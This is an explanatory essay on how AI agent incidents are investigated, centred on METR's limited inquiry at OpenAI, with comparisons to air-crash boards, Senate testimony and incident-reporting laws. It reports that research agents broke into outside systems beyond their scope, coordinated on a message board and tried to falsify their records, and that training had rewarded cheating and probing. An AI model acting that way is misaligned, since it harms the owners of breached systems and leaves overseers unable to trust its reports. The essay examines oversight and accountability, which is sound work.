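| Ablations, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | Whether that part produced the behavior | Not part of the inquiry |

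METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was one of these narrower investigations.

### The terms at OpenAI

The two METR researchers and their colleague from Redwood Research were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

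METR lists seven questions the investigators had to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The first six have close equivalents in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym.

Three topics from the proposal were left out:

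- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training, and how to correct it

OpenAI added a question about the environment, but the inquiry did not cover the three topics most useful for establishing a cause in the model itself. Studying one week of one test is not enough to establish a model's disposition.

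METR was able to investigate the agents' reasoning and concealment, and it learned a good deal about both. Its three investigators had only a few days and had to leave something out, and OpenAI studied the training on its own. Leaving training out of METR's investigation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI meant to steer the inquiry away from the model, but it means readers have only the company's word about where the behavior came from.

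The broader pattern of incidents may have mattered a great deal. A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases, cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned repairs. As a result, no outsider has examined the advice to let the run continue on June 27, or the decision to restart the tests after repairing only the server.

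The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search was likely to return too many attackers and too few agents that read the message board but did not join the attack. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check the set's coverage, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly, so a two-day inquiry would have produced a noticeably worse report.

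Investigators couldn't rerun the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into two companies' systems, but it ruled out the kind of experiments that later changed Anthropic's diagnosis. OpenAI could in principle unlock the model on a sealed network and let investigators test it there.

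### Who could edit the report

OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to OpenAI. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

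As a safeguard, METR's report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can't see the deletions, but they at least know that someone outside the company has judged whether they mattered. The statement doesn't help with questions the investigators never got to ask.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free model credits for its analysis. The investigators also knew that a report a company disliked might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

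Critics object that an inquiry on these terms isn't independent enough. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The letter on Capitol Releases asks OpenAI whether it withheld information from METR and Redwood. The Institute for Security and Technology had noted in advance that, by METR's own account, the review would be brief and not a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

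The objection is fair, but it applies mostly to the arrangement, not the findings. METR reported that the agents knew they were out of scope and tried to falsify their records, and it contradicted part of OpenAI's account of the agents' motives. These findings were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. METR considers the early access very valuable and the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for giving outsiders access, but it would be a poor one if later companies treated six days and a list of agreed questions as the standard for a full investigation.

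Longer investigations are possible. In a test METR published in October, one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents. This funding makes METR less dependent on any one company's generosity, but METR can't use it to buy access to a model.

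### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents as well, but its list of publications showed no findings on them by late November 2026. The list included two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one of them on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Those reviews assessed the company's argument about risk rather than investigating what its models did.

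In an earlier review, in October 2025, METR assessed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR commented publicly on what Anthropic had removed from the published version, and found the removals justified on balance and accurately marked. Much as at OpenAI, the company decided what to withhold and METR told readers whether the omissions mattered.

The scope of the new inquiry will be more informative than its redaction rules. Anthropic has already published experiments on the training of Mythos 5, so outsiders have specific results to check. Given access, they could repeat the comparison between the released model and the copy trained on more practice tasks, or search the training records for biased reasoning with their own classifier. If the agreement covers only the transcripts, only Anthropic will be able to test the explanation based on training.

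### What an air accident board can do

Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI agent incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems with its own staff, and work with outside specialists such as METR.

The usual model for an incident investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash of American Airlines Flight 587. The board doesn't need an airline's permission to open an investigation.

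| | The safety board, after a crash | METR and Redwood, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The board, under federal law | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Who sets the scope | The board | OpenAI and METR together |
| Documents and witnesses | The board can issue subpoenas | METR could ask |
| Testing the product | The board can examine and test the aircraft and its parts | METR could not run the main model |
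| The published report | The board decides on its findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Ordering repairs | No, it can only recommend them | No |

Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the board's investigations because they know their aircraft best, but the board leads the work and writes the conclusions. An AI board would need the same help, since few people outside a developer understand how it trained a particular model.

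Federal law also bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages after a crash. AI companies have no comparable protection, and their legal risk is growing. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

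Liability could help or hinder investigations. A court deciding whether a design was reckless would have to ask about the model, and could order the developer to produce its training records. But a developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to keep a sentence like "our training rewarded this" out of any voluntary report. Under the aviation rule, the board explains the crash, and courts separately decide who pays, using other evidence.

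Investigators of AI agents would need some powers that crash investigators don't. The most urgent is the power to order the developer to preserve the exact model, its harness and its training records before anyone repairs or deletes them. (A group of state attorneys general has already told OpenAI to preserve records.) Investigators would also need to run the model on a sealed network, search the training data on the developer's premises, and have new versions trained with one part changed. This retraining could be very expensive. METR relied on OpenAI's credits just to analyze the records, so investigators without a large computing budget would depend on the companies they were investigating.

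Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over air accident investigators, who usually receive the aircraft in pieces. A model can still be intact after an incident, which lets investigators run it through the same situation a thousand times.

A board would not guarantee that anyone fixes the model. In the DC-10 case, investigators recommended changes, but the regulator ordered them only after a second accident. A board also could not investigate every deleted database. It would probably take a few severe cases a year, and the shop would still depend on its supplier.

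### What witnesses told the Senate

Compulsory access came up on September 30 at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, one of five witnesses, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public.

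LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* summarises two other witnesses' proposals about access. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted qualified outside researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development.

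Under Hobbhahn's proposal, an outsider working inside OpenAI in May might have seen the first message board and asked what the training was rewarding. An investigation that starts after the event comes too late for this. METR arrived in late July, when the model was already locked away. However, a researcher who spends years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, which is one reason to have a separate body for the worst incidents.

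The bills before Congress mostly do not address incident investigation. One, sponsored by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. A bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors whom the Commerce Department accredits, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Tests and audits may prevent some incidents, but they do not replace an investigator with the authority to find out why a particular one happened.

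### What the law already requires

Existing laws on AI incidents mainly require companies to report them. They differ a good deal in whether they ask for causes.

| Rule | First report | Later reports | What it asks about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution | A root cause analysis |
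| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The developer may amend its report | A short, plain description of the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours | No fixed date for a final report | A short description, with no root cause analysis |

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models. The Act also covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. After a serious incident, the provider of such a system must inform the authorities before changing it in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This closely resembles the advice to save the records before repairing anything.

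The state laws cover few incidents like those described here. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the second description or a similar one, and whether it did is open to dispute. The shop's loss of its database falls far below the reporting threshold.

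### Do short deadlines favor environmental causes?

No one has tested this directly, but the two best-documented cases of 2026 allow a rough answer. For OpenAI, the table counts days from July 20, when the company realised that its agents were probably involved in the Hugging Face breach. For Anthropic, it counts from July 24, by which time the company had found its first three incidents.

| | First public account | Main explanation | Later account | What it added about the model |
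|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Day 1 | A security incident involving very capable models | Day 37 | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing |
| Anthropic | Day 6 | A fault in the harness and operations | Day 47 | Biased reasoning, and practice tasks left out of training |

Both first accounts came out well within California's 15-day deadline, and both mainly emphasized environmental or security causes. The explanations that included training as a cause took five to seven weeks. If the law had required only the first account, and the companies had done only what the law required, the recorded causes would be an open network connection and a software flaw. New York's deadline would have required Anthropic to write its report three days earlier than the one it later corrected.

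These are only two cases, and neither company was writing for a regulator. Both were under heavy public scrutiny, which may be why they kept investigating. A developer whose incident attracts no attention has less reason to write a second account.

Short deadlines are still worth having. A report within 72 hours can warn other companies about a stolen password or an open flaw while the warning is useful, and nobody should delay it for a study of the training data. The problem arises when no later report follows. California lets a developer amend its report, but a company that has closed its tickets may see no need to.

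The EU's arrangement is better in this respect. Both of the later accounts would have been ready before a final report was due, even if the 60 days had started on the day of discovery. However, the code doesn't clearly require anyone to examine the model's training. It calls for the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, and the factors it names are the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. A company could report a badly worded prompt and a missing filter, both environmental causes, and reasonably think it had complied. If the code also named training as a factor, that report would be visibly incomplete.
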